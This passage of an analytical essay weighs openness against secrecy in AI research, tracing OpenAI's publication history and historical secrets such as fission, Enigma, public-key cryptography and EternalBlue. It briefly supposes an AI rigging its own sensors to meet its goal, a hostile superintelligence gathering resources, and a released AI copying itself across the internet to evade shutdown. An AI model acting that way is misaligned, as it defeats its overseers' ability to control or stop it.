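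Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was yet working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI did harm by drawing money and attention away from groups studying how to give such a machine the right goals. His example was the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, which had just made what he called its largest grant ever in return for a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was bigger than the funder's recent grants to MIRI and three similar organisations combined.

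In this second argument, Hoffman objected to presenting work that was nowhere near superintelligence as a route to safe superintelligence. He said that if OpenAI's work was of this kind, it was better to share it than not, since the benefits would be large and widely spread. Only the first argument counts against openness, and even there most of the harm comes from OpenAI's existence, which secrecy would not have changed.

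### How far AI resembles the Model T bomb

The parable works because anybody can afford the bomb, a single mistake destroys half the world, and nothing can protect the neighbours. AI might lack one or more of these properties.

Cost is the easiest to check. OpenAI reports that by early 2017 it had realised that human-level AI would take vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later released, Sutskever estimated that the hardware might ultimately cost less than $10 billion. If only a few dozen organisations can build the system, the most reckless of them is probably less reckless than the most reckless household would be. But this protection, like the one Hibbard relied on, lasts only until a developer releases trained parameters.

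It is much harder to say whether a single mistake with AI would be so destructive. A commenter called Mark argued that a botched AI would more likely be a dud. An AI that can adjust its own sensors can easily reach its goal by feeding itself the readings it is looking for, and it will then do nothing else. A developer skilled enough to prevent this would already have a good deal of control over the machine. Another commenter, Muga Sofer, replied that there are many degrees of skill between building a dud and having that control. A developer has to fix the bugs that make an AI useless before discovering the bugs that make it dangerous, so a moderately competent one could build an AI that works well enough to do terrible damage.

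As for protection, a commenter called HlynkaCG pointed out that even a hostile superintelligence would need time to acquire tools and resources. During that time, people who understood how such systems work might recognise what was happening and resist, and secrecy would leave fewer people able to do so. With a hemisphere-sized explosion, there would be no time to resist. HlynkaCG's argument is the same as Altman's, and both are weaker the faster the takeoff.

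Secrecy at OpenAI could also leave the research to less careful developers. In vV_Vv's version of the parable, the elites destroy their findings at the last moment and leave nuclear research to secretive corporations racing to build commercial nuclear rockets that fly in the Earth's atmosphere. A company under pressure to beat its competitors fits the description of Dr. Amoral. Alexander's argument requires Dr. Good to be ahead, and if Dr. Amoral is already ahead, publication may help the careful developers catch up.

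### How long the findings would stay secret

Alexander's case for secrecy depends on how long unpublished work stays secret, but he wrote little about that. He closed with the example of the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It mostly failed to press its advantage and let the Russians steal the designs, he wrote, and things turned out "pretty okay". He meant to show that a temporary monopoly is tolerable, but the example also weakens his case because it shows that a determined rival can end a monopoly by theft.

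Commenters also doubted that there was much to keep secret. quiot, who claimed to be an academic AI researcher who knew many people at OpenAI, wrote that much of the work done at universities and even companies was already freely available. Apple, which kept its work secret, was reportedly struggling to hire researchers. Another commenter, Murphy, had a classmate who used published papers to write a translation program that scored only a few points below Google's. He suggested that Dr. Evil could subscribe to the journals too. Alexander conceded some of this but thought that open-sourcing a superintelligence would be a problem on a different scale from sharing ideas about translation.

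Vox Imperatoris went further and argued that harsh controls would be either useless or unnecessary. If safety requires nearly everyone on Earth to cooperate in keeping a secret, the controls will fail, and if it doesn't, they aren't needed. Daniel Kokotajlo found it "a little too convenient" that, on this argument, no possible world contains a danger that people could do something about. He was right to object, because a secret doesn't have to last forever to be useful. A two-year delay might help a great deal if Dr. Good needs eighteen months to finish testing, but very little if he needs twenty years.

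A commenter named Chris proposed that OpenAI publish while AI was weak, learn from the results, and stop if a fast takeoff began to look likely. Another, Arndt, mostly agreed but doubted that anyone would stop in time.

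## The middle position: open at first, closed later

In 2016, better-known people also supported the proposal Chris made under Alexander's essay, to publish while AI is weak and stop if it becomes dangerous. Bostrom and Krakovna each published a version of it, and Sutskever proposed one privately to Musk. They agreed that the right degree of openness depends on what a laboratory shares and when. OpenAI has since followed roughly the course they described, so its record gives some idea of how the position works in practice.

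### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

Bostrom was most confident about sharing safety methods, which he called "unambiguously good" provided that a laboratory does not give away too much else in the process. Outsiders can also improve the methods. Developers can easily tell when a system is weak, because it fails in front of them, but an unsafe system may look fine until its safety matters. They are therefore more likely to fool themselves about safety than about ability, and they need outside critics more when judging safety.

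He also welcomed openness about a project's goals, values and governance. Projects whose aims appeal to many people gain the most from announcing them, and doing so may build trust. A laboratory that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to skip safety tests to beat it.

Openness about capabilities was harder to judge. People who know what AI can do, and what it will probably do next, can prepare for it. But a laboratory that learns it is just behind may skimp on safety to catch up. In one simple mathematical model that Bostrom cites, this transparency makes the race more dangerous on average, even when it doesn't help anyone build anything. He also expected disagreement over who should be told, but did not take sides. Technocrats might prefer to inform only a few people, because they think public debate over genetically modified crops in Europe delayed useful technology.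 Supporters of direct democracy would reply that the matter is too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders.

Whether it is wise to share science and source code depends on the timing. Bostrom's main objection was that sharing would bring many developers close to advanced AI at the same time, and none could pause for safety work without risking falling behind. This applies only to knowledge that would otherwise still be secret at that point. If dangerous AI is a long way off, anything a laboratory could publish now would have spread by then even if it had been kept secret at first. A laboratory might therefore publish freely for years, enjoy the benefits, and stop before the final stage. Bostrom thought much the same about data, except that some data sets contain private information and many are useful for only one application.

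The middle position is hard to apply because it is difficult to know which stage research has reached. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. It looked like ordinary early-stage science, but five years later Google was hurrying to compete with ChatGPT.

### A promise that can be withdrawn

OpenAI's founders wanted openness to stop anyone from monopolising advanced AI. The last discoveries matter most for that purpose, and the middle position keeps them secret. As Bostrom put it, a reversible policy of openness cannot serve as a "credible commitment" to share the fruits of advanced AI, so it loses one of the main reasons for being open. A laboratory that did bind itself to openness would have to publish even after learning that publication would be disastrous.

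The missing commitment matters for safety as well as fairness. Bostrom argued that developers who expected a full share of the benefits, even if they lost the race, would have less reason to put speed first. A smaller laboratory that trusts the leader to share can wait rather than race. But if the leader may close at any moment, the laboratory has to prepare for that, and the leader's earlier publications have helped it do so. Opening first and closing later could therefore leave the leader with well-equipped rivals who do not trust it.

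In a note, Bostrom added a reason to start closed and open later instead. A laboratory can publish a secret method at any time, but it can't make the method secret again. If closing is harder than opening, a laboratory that starts closed keeps more options.

The dilemma is less severe if a laboratory can promise to share the gains without promising to publish the code. Bostrom suggested that developers might own stock in one another, run joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate, perhaps with a neutral third party to monitor their progress. A shareholder in the winning laboratory would profit even if its code stayed secret. But these arrangements would do more to reassure other laboratories than the public, most of whom would own no shares.

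### Which parts of a system to publish

Krakovna accepted Bostrom's view that openness about strategy is beneficial and focused on technical information. She thought papers and data were more essential to research than code, and less dangerous because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. She considered it "extremely unsafe" to release everything needed to run a human-level AI, especially before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Anyone with enough computing power could start it, and it might copy itself across the internet before anyone could shut it down.

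She also opposed a complete ban on releasing code. A ban would be impractical because researchers want recognition and need to check one another's results, and it would hold back some code that helps with safety. She therefore suggested publishing the part of a system's code that specifies its goal, but not the part that makes it good at achieving that goal.

That suggestion now looks less practical, because the part Krakovna considered most important for the public to see has turned out to be among the hardest to show. Training shapes a model's aims and skills in the same parameters, so today's models have no separate file that specifies what they are trying to do. A company can publish a description of the behaviour it wants, but outsiders cannot tell from the description whether the model behaves that way.

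Krakovna saw that outsiders would struggle to verify how much a company was sharing, and that nobody could easily enforce complete openness or complete secrecy. She proposed that the leading companies write joint guidelines, which she thought would have little downside.

### What Sutskever told Musk

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* on 2 January 2016. OpenAI masked his name when it first published the exchange, but it appears in a court document from the 2026 trial, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces. Hassabis told Musk that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a new competitor, but that has no bearing on whether Alexander was right.

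Sutskever summarised Alexander's worry about a hard takeoff and offered no counter-arguments. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

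Sutskever had reached much the same policy as Bostrom, but for a different reason. Bostrom favoured early openness because it would spread useful technology with little long-term harm, while Sutskever, at least in this email, favoured it because it would help OpenAI hire people. A laboratory that published for Sutskever's reason could stop as soon as it could attract researchers in some other way, whether or not its work had become dangerous.

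OpenAI published the email on 5 March 2024, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over its founding promises. The company presented his reply as proof that he knew its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and Fortune (2024) reported that he had "signed off" on the idea. A one-word reply within five minutes is weak evidence that he had thought it through, but it shows that he was told and did not object. The main text of OpenAI's post quoted Sutskever only as far as "science", omitting his remark about recruitment. The remark appears in the full email, which the GitHub user sdan (2024) copied along with the others OpenAI released.

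### What OpenAI was telling the public

Altman had been much less guarded a few weeks earlier. In the part of Levy's interview that Slate Star Codex reprinted, he said "anything the group develops will be available to everyone" and made no exception for dangerous work.

His colleagues were more careful. Days after the launch, Fan (2015, *Inside OpenAI*) asked Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, what would happen if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. Karpathy answered that they would have to talk about it, as biologists had recently met to discuss the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He said "We are not obligated to share everything" and called the name OpenAI "a misnomer" in that sense, although they would share by default.

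OpenAI's research team answered questions on Reddit on 9 January 2016, according to Timelines Wiki. Sutskever defined "Open" almost exactly as he had to Musk a week before. In answers that Futurism collected, he said that if OpenAI discovered something that made it easy to build a malicious system, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute the result. Brockman called everything except the mission of benefiting humanity a tactic, and said that if safety and openness ever conflicted irreconcilably, OpenAI would put safety first.

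An attentive reader could therefore have learned that the openness was conditional, but someone who had read only Altman's interview would have been badly misled. In public, the team said that an unexpected discovery might force it to become less open, whereas Sutskever had told Musk that doing so would make sense in the normal course of its work. The team also did not tell Reddit users that it was sharing everything partly to recruit.

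### The charter and GPT-2

OpenAI's 2018 charter made the plan official. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much it published and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice, and the charter also makes a pledge of the kind he had recommended. If a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

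The passage on publishing gives no commercial reason for secrecy, but OpenAI's leaders had already heard one. In January 2018 a correspondent whose name OpenAI later redacted warned Musk that a laboratory unable to compete seriously with Google might be "making things worse" by working in the open, because Google could immediately copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. In the emails that sdan copied, Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman as "exactly right", although he was mainly endorsing its proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

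OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019, when it released only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and propaganda. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the time between releases let it analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

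Some of what OpenAI learned was worrying. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda for each cause. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a reliable filter would need at least 99.9%.

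Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. The full model scored only slightly higher for credibility than the version already available, 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what people can already do, was probably low.

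OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own machines, which weakens the evidence that the model was not misused. It also had only partial control over when similar models became available. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Withholding the full model delayed access to a model of its kind by nine months at most.

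Safety was probably OpenAI's real motive. It had no product to protect, and a company guarding a commercial secret would hardly have given it away before the end of the year. OpenAI did gain a lot of publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that somebody had to practice, because the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and researchers would have to create them if none existed.

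### Access through a service

OpenAI changed its approach in June 2020, offering GPT-3, a much larger successor, only as a service. The service became its first commercial product. At launch, OpenAI said that sales would pay for research, that few customers could run such a large model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily.

People in 2016 had barely considered this arrangement. Sutskever's idea that everyone should get the "fruits" came closest, but he did not say how they would. Perhaps people overlooked the arrangement because they were imagining a machine that would make its owner all-powerful, and they would not have expected such an owner to rent it out.

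After releasing GPT-2, OpenAI had to search the internet for signs of misuse and could have done little about any it found. When it runs a model as a service, it can search its own records for misuse and change the model for everyone at once. A service can also reach people who would never install a model themselves. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, signed up a million users in five days and had about 800 million three years later, by Willison's account.

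The developer's control has drawbacks for the people who depend on it. In May 2025 a court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve its records of users' conversations, including deleted chats, and the order stood until the autumn. A developer can also stop offering a model, though people who have downloaded a model can keep using it. When GPT-5 came out that August, Altman said that paying subscribers could keep using the older GPT-4o while OpenAI watched usage and considered how long to offer it.

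Outside researchers can query a model through a service, but they cannot inspect its parameters. The service also exposes some of what it is meant to protect, because a customer can use the answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. Nor does offering a service resolve Bostrom's dilemma. A company can raise its prices, change its rules or stop serving a whole country, so access through a service is at least as easy to withdraw as a policy of publishing.

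Safety and profit are hard to tell apart here, because restricting access both keeps out abusers and lets a company charge fees. OpenAI needed money. It had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024. The timing of a launch can sometimes show which motive is stronger. According to a Forbes report that Willison quotes, OpenAI shelved its chatbot in the autumn of 2022, then changed its mind after its more specialised projects failed to catch on and rival tools such as Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, became popular. On that account, competition had more to do with the launch of ChatGPT than safety did.

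### GPT-4 and the return of open weights

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI closed the science as well as the model. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" gave the model's exam results and discussed its risks, but omitted its size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason for the moment, and that safety would matter more later.

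This was close to what Bostrom had recommended for the late stage, which was to disclose capabilities and safety work but withhold the science. A company that cared only about profit would have withheld the same things, so OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 is poor evidence that it was following the middle position. Sutskever's own ranking of the reasons for the secrecy is evidence against that interpretation.

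Commercial motives can favour openness too. In the October 2022 email, which Willison reproduces, Altman proposed releasing a small open model before "Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He told the board that the release would discourage others from publishing models of similar power and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The founders had argued for openness because it would give AI to more people, but Altman was now proposing it partly to keep competitors out.

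OpenAI did not release that model. Altman returned to the subject on Reddit at the end of January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and changing the strategy was not its highest priority. He also predicted in the same session that OpenAI would keep making better models but would have a smaller lead than in previous years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

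A smaller lead weakens both kinds of reason for secrecy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once refused to release open models partly because Chinese firms would try to use its technology. Once a Chinese firm was giving away a strong model, that refusal protected much less. OpenAI was also losing influence among programmers because of it, as well as business from customers who wanted to run a model on a laptop, phone or robot.

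In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after testing what a malicious user could train them to do. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which was more capable, only as a service. Bostrom and Sutskever expected a laboratory to be open in one period and closed in the next, whereas OpenAI was now releasing the weights of models somewhat behind its best while keeping the best ones closed. It can never take gpt-oss back, but it has not committed to releasing anything stronger.

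In 2026 OpenAI's strongest models are still available only through its own services. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman promises people access to AI in his 2026 principles but leaves out the possibility of many competing providers.

Altman also promises that the company will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. Brockman promised much the same on Reddit in 2016, except where an explanation would itself be unsafe. OpenAI has partly kept that promise. It warned in its charter that it would publish less, and it acknowledged what it left out of the GPT-4 report. But Sutskever's plan to become less open stayed private for eight years, until OpenAI needed it for a lawsuit.

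## Has secrecy worked before? Nuclear weapons, cryptography, software flaws and pathogens

A laboratory that publishes early and closes later, as OpenAI did, must be able to keep a secret once it decides to. OpenAI's founders doubted that anyone could keep advanced AI secret for long, and they based their case for sharing it on that doubt. Alexander thought even a temporary secret was worth having, and cited the American nuclear monopoly as an example. Neither discussed the history in detail.

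Whether secrecy has worked depends on what the secret's owner wanted from it. A bank wants its customers' passwords to stay secret forever, while a general planning an invasion needs secrecy only until the troops have landed. Most famous technological secrets came out eventually, but several first gave their owners years to do something useful.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The distrust of security through secrecy goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist in Paris who published two articles on military ciphers in 1883. He held that a cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short piece of information that sets up the system for a particular message or day.

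His reasons were practical. An army has to give its cipher equipment to many operators, and sooner or later one of them deserts or leaves a machine behind in a retreat. Changing the key then takes minutes, while replacing all the machines may take years. A designer who keeps the mechanism secret also gets no help from outsiders who might notice its flaws.

Kerckhoffs warned against secrecy as a system's only defence, but he did not say that designers must publish. An agency can build a cipher that would stay secure if published and still keep it secret, so that an attacker has one more thing to find out. James Ellis, a cryptographer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists gain by publishing first, but that cryptography is worth most when potential adversaries know least about it.

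The principle applies even less to weapons. A bomb design, like a complete AI system, has no key that its publisher can hold back. Outside criticism of a published cipher helps the people who rely on it, but finding a mistake in a published bomb design helps somebody build a better bomb.

### The physicists' pact

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons for five years before anyone knew how to make one. In the early 1930s he realised that if a particle striking an atomic nucleus released two more, and each of those struck another nucleus, the result would be an enormously powerful chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Weart used the physicists' letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

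In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. A bomb would be possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. Enrico Fermi of Columbia University answered "Nuts!" when Szilard, by then in New York, urged him to keep work on this question secret.

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who headed the leading French group. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nothing should be published if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter itself was much more tentative. In it, Szilard said that steps might perhaps be necessary and promised a cable if anyone agreed on them. No cable came for weeks, so in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

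The number of neutrons was still unpublished, and Szilard's friends came close to keeping it that way. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted a majority decision and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay his team's papers. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the most respected nuclear physicist, thought it would be very hard to keep important results from military experts, but he went along. At the end of March the group finally cabled Paris.

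Joliot refused. His team had read a news agency's mistaken report that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the discovery. The Washington physicists had seen a different and harmless effect. The French also strongly doubted that everyone would honour such a pact. If others published first, the team might lose the credit and, with it, funding for its nuclear power research. On 22 April they reported that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the report convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

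A year later the physicists succeeded. Szilard held back his paper on reactors in February 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so it would make a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. After two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's route without noticing the connection, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him all papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, without government involvement.

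This secret may have mattered a great deal. German scientists measured carbon themselves later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German project had other troubles, including a shortage of money and official interest, so the evidence hardly supports a stronger claim.

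The physicists kept only a narrow part of their work secret. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of public reactions to the discovery, found that it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer. Breit's committee could hide only particular measurements and calculations, which others would need time to repeat. The missing papers were themselves a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing anything about fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

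The pact also differed from a company's or a government's secrecy. A single owner can decide to keep quiet, but a shared norm of restraint fails if one capable group stays outside it, and each member has to believe that the others will comply. Szilard and Breit came to understand that physicists lost out by holding back their work. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name for themselves, and Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original date. War helped more than either idea. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 history of the bomb project, that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed doing, so a few refugees from Europe made most of the early effort at secrecy.

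### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The American government took over guarding the secret, but spies passed it to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested one. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date.

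The spies saved the Soviet Union some time, but probably not much. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without their help. It had excellent physicists, who knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. They also had Smyth's history, which the American government published within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, and which described in general terms how the project had made its materials. Uranium was a serious obstacle, and the first Soviet reactor relied heavily on uranium that Soviet troops had found in Germany.

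So the secret lasted four years from Hiroshima, and perfect security might have stretched that to six or seven. Such a delay is valuable only if the country holding the secret uses the time. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the monopoly ended without an agreement. Alexander was right that the world survived the loss of the secret, but it survived because both sides feared retaliation, and perhaps because they were lucky. That offers little reassurance about releasing another such secret.

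### A bomb from the library

By the 1960s American officials wanted to know how much protection the remaining nuclear secrets gave. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The test was known as the Nth Country Experiment because it imitated whichever country might build a bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about it.

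David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. They could use the laboratory's computers and its unclassified library, but had to avoid secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have shown them they were on the right track. They chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because it was more interesting, and finished after about three years. The laboratory told them their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

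Three physicists were therefore able to work out most of the wartime secret from published sources. James Frank, who edited the experiment's report, doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of those with American doctorates. Nobody built the bomb either, and Frank pointed out that blueprints convey much less than people imagine. People who build bombs also rely on tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and from experienced colleagues.

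The materials were a much bigger obstacle than the design. According to the experiment's estimate, an Nth country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, and then $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people, mostly to make plutonium. A small team can work out a design unobserved, but an industrial plant is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. This is a large part of why nuclear weapons have spread slowly. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine, although the principles of the bomb have been public for most of that time. Treaties and alliances also helped, since many countries that could have built a bomb decided not to.

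Scarce materials can protect the world even when a bomb design is very simple. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude bomb but found it too simple to describe safely. Taylor kept the method secret, but mentioning that it existed was enough to give it away: another physicist, Peter Zimmerman, read the interview and worked out a design himself. Nielsen thinks it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium needed, and that governments control the supply.

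Nielsen was discussing Bostrom's thought experiment about a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. It resembles Alexander's parable of the Model T bomb. Bostrom commented that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". If it had been easy, secrecy about the design would have been almost the only protection, and a few years of it would have been very valuable.

### Reading Enigma

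During the Second World War, Britain kept secret that it was reading messages Germany had encrypted on its Enigma machines, even though thousands of people knew. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park built on earlier work by Polish mathematicians. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, attributed their success to a few flaws in Enigma's otherwise brilliant design, clever mathematics, early computers and some espionage.

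The British had to hide the fact that they could read Enigma messages, because Germany could have responded by changing the machine. They did not need to hide how it worked, which the Germans already knew. When the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a version with an extra rotor in February 1942, the Allies could not read their messages for most of the year. To avoid arousing suspicion, British commanders often sent an aircraft to "discover" a convoy that the codebreakers had already found. German officers investigated their losses more than once and concluded that Enigma was safe.

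Britain kept the secret from Germany until the end of the war, and the British public learned of it only in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, did pass decoded messages to the Soviet Union. His leak did not expose the secret to Germany, the country Britain needed to keep it from, so accounts of a leaked secret should specify who received it.

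### An invention made twice

GCHQ's next great secret was less useful to it. In the 1960s cryptographers believed that two people could communicate securely only if they already shared a secret, usually a key, and delivering keys to the armed forces was expensive and tiresome. Ellis then came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company describing an odd way to protect a call. The recipient adds noise to the line, so an eavesdropper hears only a muddle, but the recipient knows what noise he added and can subtract it. They need no shared secret, because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

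Ellis worked out that written messages could in theory have the same protection. He circulated a proof inside GCHQ in January 1970 but, by his own account, was too weak at number theory to find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers and announces only their product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily reverse this, but anyone else would first have to factorise *N*, which is extremely hard when the primes are large.

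For example, suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so *N* is 15, and the message is 2. Two to the power 15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so the sender transmits 8. The recipient uses the primes to calculate two exponents, here 3 and 1. Eight to the power 3 is 512, which leaves 2 when divided by 5, and 8 to the power 1 leaves 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 both times is the original message, 2. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that would stay secure if the enemy knew everything but the key, and in this one the enemy may know even the number that the sender uses to encrypt.

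Outsiders caught up quickly. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in California proposed the general idea in June 1976, over six years after Ellis. In November they published a method for agreeing on a key that Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ had written up only three months earlier, although he had thought of it well before. In April 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, a little over three years after Cocks had come up with a special case of it. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

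GCHQ's silence could not stop others from making the same discovery independently, because several good mathematicians were thinking about related problems. GCHQ gained little from its lead because the calculations were too demanding for the computers of the time. Secrecy may also have led it to miss some ideas. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that GCHQ's inventors did not think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. He also writes that they did not see their invention as a way to solve the problem of distributing keys, but this is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which begins with that problem.

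The public benefited greatly from the rediscovery. Hannigan said that almost every aspect of life online now relies on this kind of encryption. He also admitted that GCHQ had not been "instinctively keen to share". That reluctance is understandable, since much of his speech concerned terrorists and criminals who use the same kind of encryption to hide.

### EternalBlue

In software, the secret is often a flaw in someone else's program. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found one in Microsoft Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Former employees quoted in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* called the resulting intelligence "unreal" and compared using the tool to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials wondered whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret for more than five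 years.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting stolen NSA tools online. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. In April the group released EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom.

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England's National Health Service, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts, and five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Health officials estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reported that WannaCry and NotPetya, another attack using the stolen tools, each caused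 billions of dollars in damage.

A group of spies got hold of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers did. Symantec's *Buckeye* traced a version of DoublePulsar, another of the leaked tools, to the group, which had been using it since March 2016. The group's versions differed from the leaked ones, and Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* reported Symantec's explanation that the spies had recovered the tools from attacks against them. Secure storage could not prevent this kind of loss because, unlike Bletchley Park's codebreakers, who only had to listen to enemy messages, the NSA had to send its tools to its enemies' computers to use them.

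A stolen hacking tool is also easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because building a bomb requires scarce materials. Someone who learns only that a software flaw exists still needs time and skill to exploit it, but the Shadow Brokers released finished programs that a novice could run. The trained parameters of an AI model raise the same concern.

The damage would have been worse without the NSA's warning, which gave people two months to install the patch. American computers mostly escaped. On the first evening, a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking any more machines. But many organisations had not acted in those two months. Every infected part of the health service was running Windows without the patch or in a version too old for normal support, even though the service's technical agency had sent urgent alerts in March and April.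 Before the attack, the agency had inspected 88 trusts' cyber-security, and all had failed.

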